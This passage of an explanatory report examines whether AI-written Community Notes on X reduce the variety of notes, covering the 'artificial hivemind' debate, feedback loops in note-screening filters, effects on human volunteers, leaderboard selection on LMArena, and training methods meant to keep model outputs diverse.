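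The size of the effect is also disputed. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that two answers to the same request are bound to be similar. As a reference point, Jiang and colleagues had used the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which was 0.1 to 0.2, though they describe it only as a guide to the scale. Schaeffer's team instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of these pairs had a similarity above 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas.

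Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8, the level Jiang and colleagues describe as strong convergence. Among all pairs of answers from the same model, 61% did, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That share is two to three times as high, but the gap does not show how much more uniform models are than people. People who answer the same request also repeat each other's ideas, so their answers would probably pass 0.8 more often than pairs chosen for having different ideas.

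Jiang and colleagues also found that the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models on average. An average of one would mean the models were completely distinct. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 models. Eight lies between these two numbers, and nobody has worked out what number to expect from 25 truly different writers.

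The best-known example in the dispute is the request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two groups of answers, one about a river and one about a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, 90.2% mentioned a river and 3.3% mentioned weaving. In 750 answers from 15 newer models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5% mentioned a river. These results correct Jiang's description, but the answers still varied little. Of the 12 topics Schaeffer's team tried, time produced the most repetition within models, so it was an unusually favourable example for Jiang's case. Across all 12, though, the average similarity among a newer model's answers was still 0.805, in line with the original finding.

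The river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so models may only be reproducing what people write. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to test this by collecting answers from people online, but abandoned the comparison because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

### What this means for AI-written notes

The earlier sections compare AI and human Community Notes on ratings, success rates and timing, none of which measures whether AI notes are more similar to each other than human notes are. The warning by Li and colleagues therefore has to rest on the theory of reward training and on experiments with summaries, survey questions and chatbot answers.

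Those experiments apply only partly to notes. A note has to correct a particular claim, so good notes on the same post should agree about the facts, and some loss of variety would reflect fewer mistakes. The summarisation experiment is probably the closest parallel, because summaries and notes are both short and must stay close to a source. In that experiment, reinforcement learning reduced variety mainly among summaries of the same post and much less across posts. That is mildly reassuring for someone reading notes on many subjects, but less so for raters choosing between several notes on one post.

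Notes could also grow more alike across the site because one system writes so many of them, apart from any effect of training. The Community Writer accounts for 52% of Helpful notes, so two Helpful notes picked at random would both be its work about 27% of the time. Any habits of its two writing models will recur across the site, even if each model is no more repetitive than a typical volunteer. A large group of volunteers with equally strong but different habits would produce a more varied collection.

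X publishes its notes, so researchers can measure much of this directly. They could compare one AI writer's notes with one prolific volunteer's, on similar posts and at similar lengths, and then compare the whole pool of notes before and after September 2025. They could use the lexical, semantic and viewpoint measures described earlier, and compare the cited web pages to find differences in evidence. Volunteers can also use chatbots to draft their notes, so researchers can't assume those notes are entirely human-written.

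Such a comparison would not identify the cause, but researchers could look for it by comparing CN Grok's notes with the general Grok model's notes on posts where the Community Writer submits both. If CN Grok's notes were more similar to each other than the general model's were, that would suggest that its special training had narrowed them, although differences between the two models' prompts could also contribute. Separating an effect of the examples from an effect of the ratings would also require training details that X has not published.

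## Whether a crowd judges worse when its options are alike

Nobody has yet measured whether AI notes resemble each other more than human notes do. If they do, raters have less to choose from, and X's designers rely on that choice to keep people in charge. The loss could be large or trivial, depending on how much the notes differ in quality and whether anybody would have written the missing notes.

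### The best of five notes

Suppose five people each write a note on the same post, and the quality of each note is an independent draw from a bell curve. The best of the five will on average be 1.16 standard deviations better than a typical note. Now suppose the five writers all use the same language model and the same sources, so their notes tend to be good or bad together. Raters can gain only from the part of the quality that differs between notes. If the qualities of any two notes have a correlation of c, then

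gain from choosing = √(1 − c) × gain with independent notes

At c = 0.9, the best of five is only 0.37 standard deviations above the mean. The table gives the average gain for other cases.

| Notes to choose from | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.79 |

Three independent notes would give a gain of 0.85, more than a hundred notes at c = 0.9.

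Similarity also matters in Community Notes, which displays any note that passes a threshold rather than only the best one. If a note has to be at least one standard deviation above average to appear, a single note has a 16% chance. The chance that at least one of five notes appears is 58% if the notes are independent, but about 26% if c = 0.9.

Raters also misrank notes more often when the notes are alike. Suppose their average score for a note differs from its true quality by an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. They score the better of two notes higher 85% of the time if the notes are independent, but 68% of the time at c = 0.9, although they judge each note as accurately as before. With five notes, these errors reduce the gain from 1.16 to 1.04 if the notes are independent, and from 0.37 to 0.20 at c = 0.9. In this sense a crowd judges worse when its options are alike, though each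 mistake matters less because the notes are closer in quality.

However, few posts have five notes. In October 2024, posts with at least one note had about 1.7 on average, so on many posts raters can only accept or reject a single note.

### When variety does not help

A writer with little variety can still serve readers better if its typical note is good enough. In the example, its average note would have to be 0.80 standard deviations better for the best of its five notes to match the best of five independent ones. On a post that would get only one note, any improvement in the average helps readers.

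The seven-month study by the R Street Institute suggests that AI writers have a better average than human writers, at least on the posts they choose. Seven AI writers wrote more than 2,000 notes each, and over 86% of each one's notes with a verdict were Helpful, compared with 68.5% for people. Human writers' success rates also looked more varied, with clusters near 0%, 50% and 100%. The clusters probably reflect small numbers of verdicts more than differences in ability, since a person with two verdicts can only score one of those three rates.

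Some kinds of variety among notes make them harder for a crowd to judge. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* fed simulated ratings to the bridging algorithm and compared its decisions with the correct ones. When the simulated notes were strongly polarised, almost 80% of the notes the algorithm published should not have appeared. Errors fell when raters tended to rate notes from the other side. If simulated raters resemble real ones, a crowd benefits from varied raters and may judge more reliably when notes share a neutral tone. Notes with the same tone can still differ in their evidence and explanations, and losing that variety would do more harm.

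A wide choice of notes doesn't help if raters disagree about the facts. Renée DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026) describes a false claim that a candidate had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late ballot update. People proposed about fifty notes to correct it, and none reached Helpful status. Notes written by people usually succeed about 9% of the time, so if these had succeeded or failed independently at that rate, the chance of all fifty failing would have been less than 1%. The notes evidently failed for a shared reason, and DiResta attributes the failure to the raters.

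More notes have not solved this problem. In October 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of the false claims NewsGuard had identified about the US midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*. NewsGuard did not examine AI-written notes separately, but by then AI writers had been writing about half of all Helpful notes for months.

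### How a filter can hide good notes

Raters also never see the drafts that a filter removes, which can create a feedback loop. A predictor trained on past ratings scores new drafts, and the developer submits only the high-scoring ones to raters. Those ratings then train the next predictor. If the first predictor scored a style too low, that style gets no new ratings, so the next predictor has no new data that would raise its score.

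Suppose notes in a plain style succeed 10% of the time, and notes that also explain how a false claim arose would succeed 12% of the time. By bad luck, only three of the first 50 explanatory notes succeed. A result that poor or worse happens about 13% of the time. The predictor then estimates their chance of success at 6%. If the developer shows raters only notes with an estimated chance of at least 8%, raters see no more explanatory notes, and the estimate stays at 6% no matter how many plain notes they rate.

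If nine of the 50 had succeeded instead, the estimate would have been 18%. The developer would then have submitted more explanatory notes, and the ratings of those notes would have lowered the estimate towards 12%. The loop therefore corrects overestimates but can leave underestimates uncorrected indefinitely.

Parts of the Community Writer could work this way. For example, the screen that checks drafts against the Community Writer's recent failures also counts notes withdrawn by the Deletion Model. It therefore treats a predicted failure as an actual one, even if later raters would have approved the note. The screen's instructions limit the damage by telling it to reject only drafts that match a specific pattern in past failures. But the Community Writer now produces so many of the notes that any new predictor X trains on notes from across the platform will also learn largely from texts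 that earlier predictors let through.

X also sets higher quotas for AI writers whose earlier notes succeeded more often. The R Street Institute found that 22.2% of AI notes on celebrities and entertainment became Helpful, compared with 15.8% of those on politics. If those were the hit rates of two specialist writers, the quota formula published by Miller and colleagues would allow the entertainment writer 500 notes a day and the political writer 248. X calculates real hit rates differently, so these quotas are only illustrative, but a developer who wants to publish more notes still has a reason to avoid politics.

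Community Notes has several safeguards against such a loop:

- Volunteers can write about any post in any style, so raters still see notes that no screen has approved.
- The model that predicts which posts deserve a note learns from every writer's notes, and the Community Writer does not use it on the smallest feed.
- The Community Writer submits some second notes at random, so raters can compare its two writing models.

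The second notes cannot reveal a fault in the screens, because both notes must pass them. Miller and colleagues report no trial of rejected drafts, no reward for trying a new style, and no independent check of whether displayed notes are accurate.

The R Street Institute proposes training several models on the ratings of people with different politics and having them make a first assessment of every note. X would label the AI ratings, give them less weight than human ones and check them for bias, which would limit their effect on any single note. But if the AI ratings also became training data, new models would learn partly from older models' predictions rather than only from people.

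### Whether AI writers displace volunteers

Of the posts with a Helpful note in June 2026, 42% had proposed notes only from AI writers and 30% only from people. Miller and colleagues read these figures as a sign that the two complement each other. In their account, volunteers saw the AI notes on the first group of posts, found them helpful and decided not to write more. They say people remained essential for the second group, which often involved fast-moving or nuanced topics.

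Volunteers and AI had both proposed notes on the remaining 28% of posts. The other published figures imply that an AI note became Helpful, sometimes alongside a human note, on posts making up about 17 of those 28 percentage points, and that only a human note did on the other 11. Volunteers' notes could compete with AI notes across this 28%, and they often did better. But raters did not always have a real choice, because the Community Writer had withdrawn some of its notes.

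The 42% is weaker evidence than Miller and colleagues suggest. A volunteer may have planned to write a note but found that a faster AI writer had already written one. Or nobody may have been interested in the post, and the AI note was a pure gain. To tell these cases apart, X would have to keep AI writers away from a random set of posts and count the human notes there. Miller and colleagues do not report such a test.

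The R Street Institute found no sign of displacement up to March 2026. AI writers' monthly output rose from 93 notes in September 2025 to 8,109 in February, while people kept writing between about 54,000 and 70,000 a month. The median time to a verdict also fell slowly for human notes, so AI notes were not visibly delaying them. But R Street didn't count how many people were writing, and fewer people writing more notes each could produce the same totals. AI writers also accounted for only 12.7% of notes in March. R Street expected that share to be 10% to 20% by mid-2026, but the Community Writer alone reached 41% in June, so the study mostly predates the period when displacement was most likely.

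Later figures allow a rough estimate of the change in human Helpful notes. Given the 86% growth that Miller and colleagues report, there are now 186 Helpful notes a day for every 100 before the launch. If the Community Writer still produces 52% of them, as it did in June, it accounts for 97 and everyone else, including other AI writers, for 89, so human Helpful notes have fallen by at least 11%. Comparing R Street's count with the June results suggests a steeper fall, from about 170 human Helpful notes a day to no more than about 120. Both estimates combine figures from different periods, and the supply of misleading posts varies with the news, but in both, AI writers have added many more Helpful notes than people have stopped producing.

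AI may not have caused the fall, because volunteers were already leaving. A 2025 article in Indicator reported between 30,000 and 40,000 active authors a month throughout 2024, and a decline for most of 2025. Among authors who joined in the first half of 2023, 63% were still active six months after their first note, compared with 44% of those who joined in the second half of 2024. The share of notes that became Helpful also dropped, from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025, before X allowed AI writers.

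The research behind that article also tested whether AI could discourage volunteers by making their notes less likely to be displayed. It compared authors whose first note scored just above the display threshold of 0.40 with those whose first note scored just below it. The two groups' notes were probably about equally good, but having a first note displayed made an author 5% more likely to write another. This effect is too small to drive many people away. If competition from AI cut a newcomer's chance of having a first note displayed from 10% to 5%, the number who wrote again would fall by about 0.25%. AI could discourage volunteers more in other ways, for example if they keep finding a bot has already covered the post.

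### How many AI writers there really are

The share of notes from AI accounts rose quickly. CJR reported in November 2025 that eight accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes visible each day. By May 2026, according to Indicator, eight accounts were writing half. Volunteer writing was also concentrated, but in 2024 it took the top 7.5% of authors, which must have been more than 2,000 people, to write half of the Helpful notes.

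Separate accounts do not guarantee independent writers. In October 2026 DiResta reported that X runs the six AI writers that dominate Community Notes. This is consistent with Miller and colleagues' statement that the Community Writer uses several accounts, some to test experimental features and models. Its public code lists these accounts, so outsiders can check which ones it uses. The R Street Institute had described the most productive AI writers as small operators, often individuals, although it said in the same study that their identities are unknown. DiResta's finding makes the "small operators" description hard to accept for the writers that now dominate.

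AI writers other than the Community Writer also concentrate on a small part of the platform. They wrote 95% of their notes on posts from the two smaller feeds, where users have already shown strong demand, so raters will seldom see an AI note on the larger feeds that did not come from X. Of the 32 AI accounts that had published notes by June, 19 were still active, including X's own. X bans training foundation models with its content, so outside developers also have to rely on general language models for the writing, though they can vary their prompts and sources and train small screening models.

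Concentration matters more because AI writers can't submit the full range of notes that people write. X's interface only lets them submit notes that call a post misleading, while volunteers can also argue that a post is accurate, as 17.6% of human notes did in the R Street data. When a post has only AI notes, raters have to make that case themselves by marking the note as unnecessary. They gave that reason in 50.6% of Not Helpful ratings on AI notes and 42.4% of those on human notes. R Street estimates that volunteers spent about 6,900 hours over seven months on ratings that called an AI note unnecessary.

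### More versions, but too few ratings

X's Collaborative Notes feature shows raters successive versions of a note instead of competing notes. According to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, only 1.8% of collaborative notes became Helpful in the feature's first three months, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes. X treats each revision as a new note, which may explain part of the gap. But even if the 1.8% covers every version, at most 3.3% of the posts with collaborative notes had a Helpful one.

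The main obstacle is a lack of ratings. The median collaborative note had five raters, even when the researchers counted everyone who had rated any version, compared with 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human notes. Five is half the usual minimum for a Helpful status. Each new version starts with no ratings, and only 40.9% of the people who rated the first version came back for the second, so offering more versions spreads scarce ratings more thinly. Raters would need either more time or fewer near-identical versions to benefit from the improvements.

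The raters who take part had rated 936 notes on average, compared with 252 for people who rated other notes, and 83.3% had already earned the right to write their own. They were also more politically divided. Suggestions from people with strong leanings improved the helpfulness score less than suggestions from others. About 5% of all suggestions were objections to the use of AI, so some volunteers may be staying away on principle.

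These results do not show that collaborative notes displace other notes. Of the posts with a collaborative note, 76.5% had no other note. The posts may be harder or less interesting, which would also help explain the low success rate.

### Leaderboards based on votes

Public rankings of language models show what can happen when developers adapt their products to a crowd. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, a visitor enters a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula.

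*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model on the site and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. This is best-of-n selection with real votes instead of predicted ones, and it favours versions that were lucky as well as those that were good. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores had random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, and their scores differed by 17 points. They also found that training a model on data from the site more than doubled its win rate on a test built from similar requests, but did not improve its results on a general exam. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies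 they criticised, and the site's operators disputed their estimates of the effect.

In April 2025 Meta advertised that Llama 4 Maverick had come second on the leaderboard. The ranked model was an experimental version tuned for conversation, different from the one Meta released. Its answers were long and full of emojis. The site's operators said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. When they added the released version, it came 32nd. Meta did not explain how it had tuned the experimental version, so it is unclear whether predicted ratings played a part.

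If every company adapted its models to the same voters, the answers would probably become more alike in style. Votes might then depend more on content, because no model could win by its style alone. But a voter who preferred short, plain answers could not express that preference when choosing between two long, cheerful ones.

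## Methods for keeping variety while using predicted ratings

Some training objectives let a developer choose how varied the optimal output is, and in one experiment a model's answers became more varied while its results on general tests improved. People who see the narrowing from reward training as a correctable design fault can cite both. A developer can also leave the training alone and change which drafts to keep, which notes raters compare, or where people join the writing.

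### Giving diversity its own weight

Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for tying variety to closeness to the starting model. Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, gives each a separate weight:

average score + α·H(π) − β·H(π, π_ref)

H(π) is again the entropy. H(π, π_ref), the cross-entropy, rises when the model writes texts that the starting model finds unlikely. If α equals β, this is the ordinary KL penalty. The ideal solution is

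π*(y) = π_ref(y)^(β/α) · e^(r(y)/α) / Z

The table shows the effect when β is 0.1. In the middle column, 60% of raters prefer A to B, and the starting model writes both equally often. In the last column, a fluent text and a garbled one have the same score, but the starting model writes the fluent one a million times as often.

| α | Share of A | Odds of the fluent text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary KL penalty) | 98% | 1,000,000 to 1 |
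| 0.2 | 88% | 1,000 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 16 to 1 |
| 1 | 60% | 4 to 1 |

Raising α restores the minority's share but weakens the starting model's influence, including its tendency to produce readable text. Slocum and colleagues suspect that raising α also makes the model reproduce raters' errors.

The researchers trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, with values of α from 0.1 to 1.1 and sampled 16 answers to each of 500 requests. The usual way to get more varied answers is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of each next word more random. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between diversity and quality than a DPO model at higher temperatures on all nine pairings of three diversity measures with three quality measures. It did better than more refined sampling methods on six of the nine. Quality still fell as α rose, but the answers stayed mostly readable,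 whereas the DPO model produced non-words at a temperature of 1.4.

The effect of the extra variety depended on the difficulty of the task and the number of attempts. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium mathematics problems. On hard grade-school problems, Soft Preference Learning did 10% better than DPO when each model had 128 attempts, and it needed 84 attempts to match DPO's 128-attempt result. More varied models did worse with a single attempt. A post that will get only one note is closer to the single-attempt case.

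### Dividing the reward by frequency

Sinha and colleagues, who blame the average score itself, divide each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability:

scaled reward = r(o) / p(o)

The average scaled reward is the same whatever the model does, because the probabilities cancel. Training still has an effect because each update treats the current probabilities as fixed. In their simple model with one adjustable number per outcome, that number changes at the rate

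r_i − p_i · Σr

where Σr is the sum of all the outcomes' rewards. In the earlier example, notes A and B both scored 1, C scored 0, and the model wrote them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. The rates are now 0 for A, 0.4 for B and −0.4 for C, so B catches up with A instead of falling further behind. Training settles when each note's probability equals its share of the total reward, which is half each for A and B.

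On HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with a known list of valid solutions, this change to GRPO raised the share of solutions that the model found from 16% to 44% for causal graphs, from 32% to 90% for three-dimensional structures and from 10% to 61% for logical rules. In a molecule-design task, the number of different molecules above a high quality threshold rose from 418 to 1,580. These results are strong because software can count valid solutions exactly. However, the method was sensitive to its settings. With one setting, it found 44% of the causal graphs when it used groups of 16 attempts but 26% when it used groups of 32.

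This method would be harder to use on Community Notes. When each note's probability is proportional to its reward, poor notes can make up most of the output if there are many of them. If ten good notes score 0.6 each and a hundred poor ones score 0.1 each, the poor ones make up 62.5% of the output. The result also depends on where the scale's zero is, and Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero. Sinha and colleagues estimate an outcome's probability by counting how often it occurs in a group of attempts. Sixteen sampled notes will rarely include two identical texts, so the correction would usually multiply every reward by the same factor, and GRPO's usual rescaling would cancel it. A developer would first have to sort notes by argument or evidence, and notes within each category could still become alike. In the grid experiment, the corrected model kept reaching both destinations but used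 only a few of the routes to each.

### Rewarding answers for being different

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) presents MoDA, a method that trains one model to answer in several numbered roles. The prompt contains only a line such as "You are role 3", with no description of the role. During training, the model answers each request in six roles, and each answer earns

reward = λ_q × quality + λ_d × gate × distance + penalties

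The distance is between the answer's embedding and that of the most similar answer in the group. The weights λ_q and λ_d set the importance of quality and diversity. The gate is 1 if a reward model scores the answer above a threshold and 0 otherwise, so a poor answer gets no reward for being unusual. The threshold is based on the scores of five answers the untrained model gave to the same request. The penalties discourage excessive length, switching language and mentioning the role.

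The gate is important because it protects quality. When the researchers rewarded only diversity, answers were more varied than in any other version, but their quality fell sharply when the model used its roles. Adding a diversity bonus without a gate worked only for a limited range of bonus sizes, because a small bonus did little and a large one reduced quality.

The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on three sets of open-ended tasks. Distance is how far apart the model's answers to the same request are on average. Each set has its own quality scale.

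| Tasks | Distance before | Distance after | Quality before | Quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied short answers, no reasoning | 0.22 | 0.47 | 4.58 | 5.47 |
| Scientific hypotheses, no reasoning | 0.14 | 0.55 | 4.03 | 3.80 |
| Ideas for future papers, no reasoning | 0.16 | 0.18 | 4.25 | 3.96 |
| Varied short answers, with reasoning | 0.26 | 0.80 | 4.90 | 3.39 |
| Scientific hypotheses, with reasoning | 0.16 | 0.88 | 3.93 | 3.71 |
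| Ideas for future papers, with reasoning | 0.14 | 0.19 | 3.79 | 3.68 |

Quality fell in five of the six comparisons, though usually only slightly. The claim that MoDA improves quality along with diversity relies mainly on seven general tests, where average accuracy rose from 62.9% to 73.2% without reasoning and from 75.8% to 76.8% with it. But the model answered those tests without a role, so the results show that the training did no general harm but don't measure the quality of the varied answers.

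A developer can also leave out the role when a request has only one good answer. On Community Notes, a writer could propose its usual note first and use the roles only if that note failed.

### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling needs no training. Zhang and colleagues ask a model for several answers and a probability for each, and the developer can then draw one at random using those probabilities. They trace narrowing to raters' preference for typical text. Asking for several answers helps because the most typical reply to a request for five notes is a list of different notes, rather than one particular note. In creative writing, they reported that this increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking directly.

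Gains from a prompt may not carry over to another model. *Forty Shades of Blue* tested a related technique, String Seed of Thought, in which the model writes a random string and uses it to make its choices. On Qwen3-8B, the average distance between answers rose only from 0.17 to 0.23. Quality on the varied short answers fell from 4.90 to 0.46, and accuracy at following instructions fell from 79.7% to 61.9%. The designers of a competing method ran the test, which does not cover verbalized sampling. Even so, the results are a reason to test any prompting technique for notes on the model that will write them.

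Selecting among drafts can also undo the gain in variety. If a model offers five approaches to a note and ClaimOpinion always ranks the same approach first, raters see only that approach. To keep the variety, a developer would have to submit the best draft of each approach or choose at random among drafts that meet a quality threshold.

### Choosing which notes raters compare

Li and colleagues suggest rewarding a writing model for notes that are new in style or that explore a different framing or line of research, using volunteers' notes as examples. They do not give a formula for this bonus, and its size would matter. In the earlier example, the sharp note scored 0.10 less than the plain one, so training would favour it only if its bonus exceeded 0.10. But a bonus of 0.11 would also lift an unusual note with a predicted score of 0.34 above a familiar one at 0.44, even though only the familiar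 note was predicted to qualify for display. A gate like MoDA's would prevent this by giving the bonus only to notes with a predicted score of at least 0.40.

Their proposal to group near-identical notes would apply after the notes are written. In the earlier example, choosing among five notes with a correlation of 0.9 gave a gain of 0.37 standard deviations. Choosing among three notes with a correlation of 0.5 would give a gain of 0.60, and reaching the ten-rating minimum for all of them would take 30 ratings instead of 50. But software that groups notes by their embeddings might combine two notes that give different dates for the same photograph, and raters might never see the correct one.

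Li and colleagues would also adapt approved notes to new posts that repeat the same claim. This would leave more ratings for other notes but put the same text in more places.

X has built a narrower tool, the Community Writer's Revision Rejector, which compares a revised note only with the Community Writer's own earlier note on the post. According to Miller and colleagues, it prompts a model to list the differences and judge whether they matter. Additions should bring a new claim, a better source or a stronger argument, and deletions should make the note shorter, more focused or more accurate. The software then adjusts the score by how closely the wording of the two notes matches, ignoring links. A revision that only replaced a weak source with a strong one would therefore be rated almost identical in wording, even though better sourcing counts as an improvement under the prompt.

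In June 2026, the Community Writer drafted revisions for 35,993 posts and, after all the screens, submitted revisions for 1,363. Of those 1,363 posts, 78 (5.7%) got a Helpful note, compared with about 9% on the four main feeds. The lower rate is unsurprising because an earlier note had not succeeded on these posts.

The Revision Rejector reduces the number of ratings needed but is not designed to give raters a choice. The Community Writer submits second notes at random, which does give raters a choice, but only between drafts that have both passed the screens.

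### Submitting notes that the predictor would reject

To find out how often the screens block notes that would have become Helpful, X would have to submit some of the rejected drafts. The Community Writer's screens blocked drafts on about 158,000 posts in June, counting posts again if they appeared in more than one feed. Suppose it had submitted a random 1% of these, or 1,580 notes, and each had received ten ratings. If 3% had become Helpful, the margin of error would have been about 0.8 percentage points. That rate would mean the screens had blocked about 4,700 potentially Helpful notes in four weeks, more than the roughly 3,500 posts on which the Community Writer got a Helpful note in the four feeds. A rate close to zero would mean that the screens rarely block such notes.

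The trial would take 15,800 ratings, equivalent to about 52 displayed AI notes at the R Street Institute's figure of 304 ratings per displayed note. That is a small number for a measurement that nobody has published. But X cannot make volunteers rate a note, and many of the trial's notes would get fewer than ten ratings. X would also have to exempt these notes from early deletion, or another prediction would decide the outcome.

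Such notes would also correct the predictor. In the earlier example, a predictor estimated from three successes in 50 that explanatory notes succeed 6% of the time, although the true rate was 12%. If the developer submitted 200 more and 24 succeeded, the estimate would rise to 10.8%, above the 8% threshold. Plain notes would have succeeded about 20 times in 200 attempts, so the experiment would not reduce the number of Helpful notes. If the 6% estimate had been right, only about 12 explanatory notes would have succeeded, and the experiment would have produced about eight fewer Helpful notes than plain notes would have.

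X's quota rules discourage this kind of experiment. If a writer with a hit rate of 20% and a quota of 500 notes a day used 25 of them for experiments with a hit rate of 2%, its overall hit rate would fall to 19.1% and its daily quota to 446. X could avoid this by leaving randomly chosen experimental notes out of the quota calculation.

The experiment should test only the screens that predict popularity. The checks on links, images and sources should still apply, because contributors can see and share a false draft before anyone has rated it, as happened with the note about the Boston protest.

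### Where people take part in the writing

Developers can also get variety from people. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, tested at which stage of writing a short story a person adds the most. Either people or GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, did each stage: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. This produced 427 versions of stories from four prompts. Separate raters scored their creativity from 1 to 7, and the researchers measured diversity by the distance between the embeddings of stories written from the same prompt.

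Stories by AI alone averaged 5.10 for creativity and 0.19 for diversity. Stories by people alone averaged 4.35 and 0.53. The researchers then gave one kind of task to people and left the rest to the AI:

| Task given to people | Diversity of the final stories |
|---|---|
| The plan | 0.36 |
| The first draft | 0.28 |
| Both reviews | 0.21 |
| Both revisions | 0.40 |

Human reviewing added almost no diversity, because the AI often did not apply the advice or changed only the wording. Human revising added the most, since no AI edited the text after the last human revision, but these stories had the lowest average creativity (4.54). Human plans kept creativity close to the AI level, and their effect on diversity lasted. Stories from human plans and human first drafts began about equally diverse, but the later AI stages removed nearly twice as much diversity from those with human first drafts.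 The creativity scores of the four arrangements did not differ significantly, so the advantage of planning over revising is less certain than its advantage over reviewing.

If this carries over to notes, leaving the final decision to people will not by itself keep the notes varied. Rating resembles the reviewing stage, and so do the suggestions that volunteers make on Collaborative Notes. Users come closest to planning a note when they suggest sources in their request for one. X could also ask them for a sentence on what is misleading about the post. Li and colleagues go further in their proposal for Community Notes, in which people would supply material that models cannot find, such as photographs from a local event or specialist knowledge. A model would then check this material against public sources and work it into a note.

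The comparison is limited because the story writers were amateurs trying to be original, while a note has to be accurate, and because the experiment used only one model. When Li, Hu and colleagues raised the model's temperature or gave it a range of personas, its stories became more varied, but still less varied than the human ones.

### Whether the added variety is worth raters' time

Most of these experiments use a model to measure diversity, and such measures can count superficial differences as diversity. Li, Hu and colleagues found that AI-only stories became slightly more diverse with each revision, mainly because the model paraphrased them without changing the plots. Slocum and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to score two of their three diversity measures, and one of those two scores fell at the highest temperatures.

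The problem is more serious when training rewards the same kind of measure that researchers use to judge the result. Without reasoning, MoDA increased the average embedding distance across its open-ended tasks by 155%. A separate classifier, used to detect whether two answers differed in meaning, showed an increase of only 13%. The two scales are not comparable, but the gap is a reason to read the answers.

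In one published example, the untrained model was asked six times for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, and it named *To Kill a Mockingbird* every time. Given the same request, MoDA's six roles named six different books, but some were worse answers. One was a Michael Connelly crime novel that few such lists would include. Four of the six titles also unexpectedly contained the word "night" or "midnight".

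HypoSpace avoids this problem because its solutions are countable. For Community Notes, researchers could count the different sources that notes cite, or ask people whether two notes make the same argument. Raters' choices would be an even better test, because variety helps readers only if a different note succeeds where the usual one would have failed.

Critics are right that variety for its own sake can waste raters' time. Five different notes on a post that needs none take five times as much work to rate as one, and on an easy post the most reliable style is probably the best choice. The mathematics results suggest using variety where the usual approach has failed. A writer could first submit the note it predicts raters will like best and, if they don't approve it, try one with different evidence or another explanation. The Community Writer already revises notes that have not succeeded,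 but the revisions must pass screens trained on what people liked before, which may filter out the unusual notes most worth trying.
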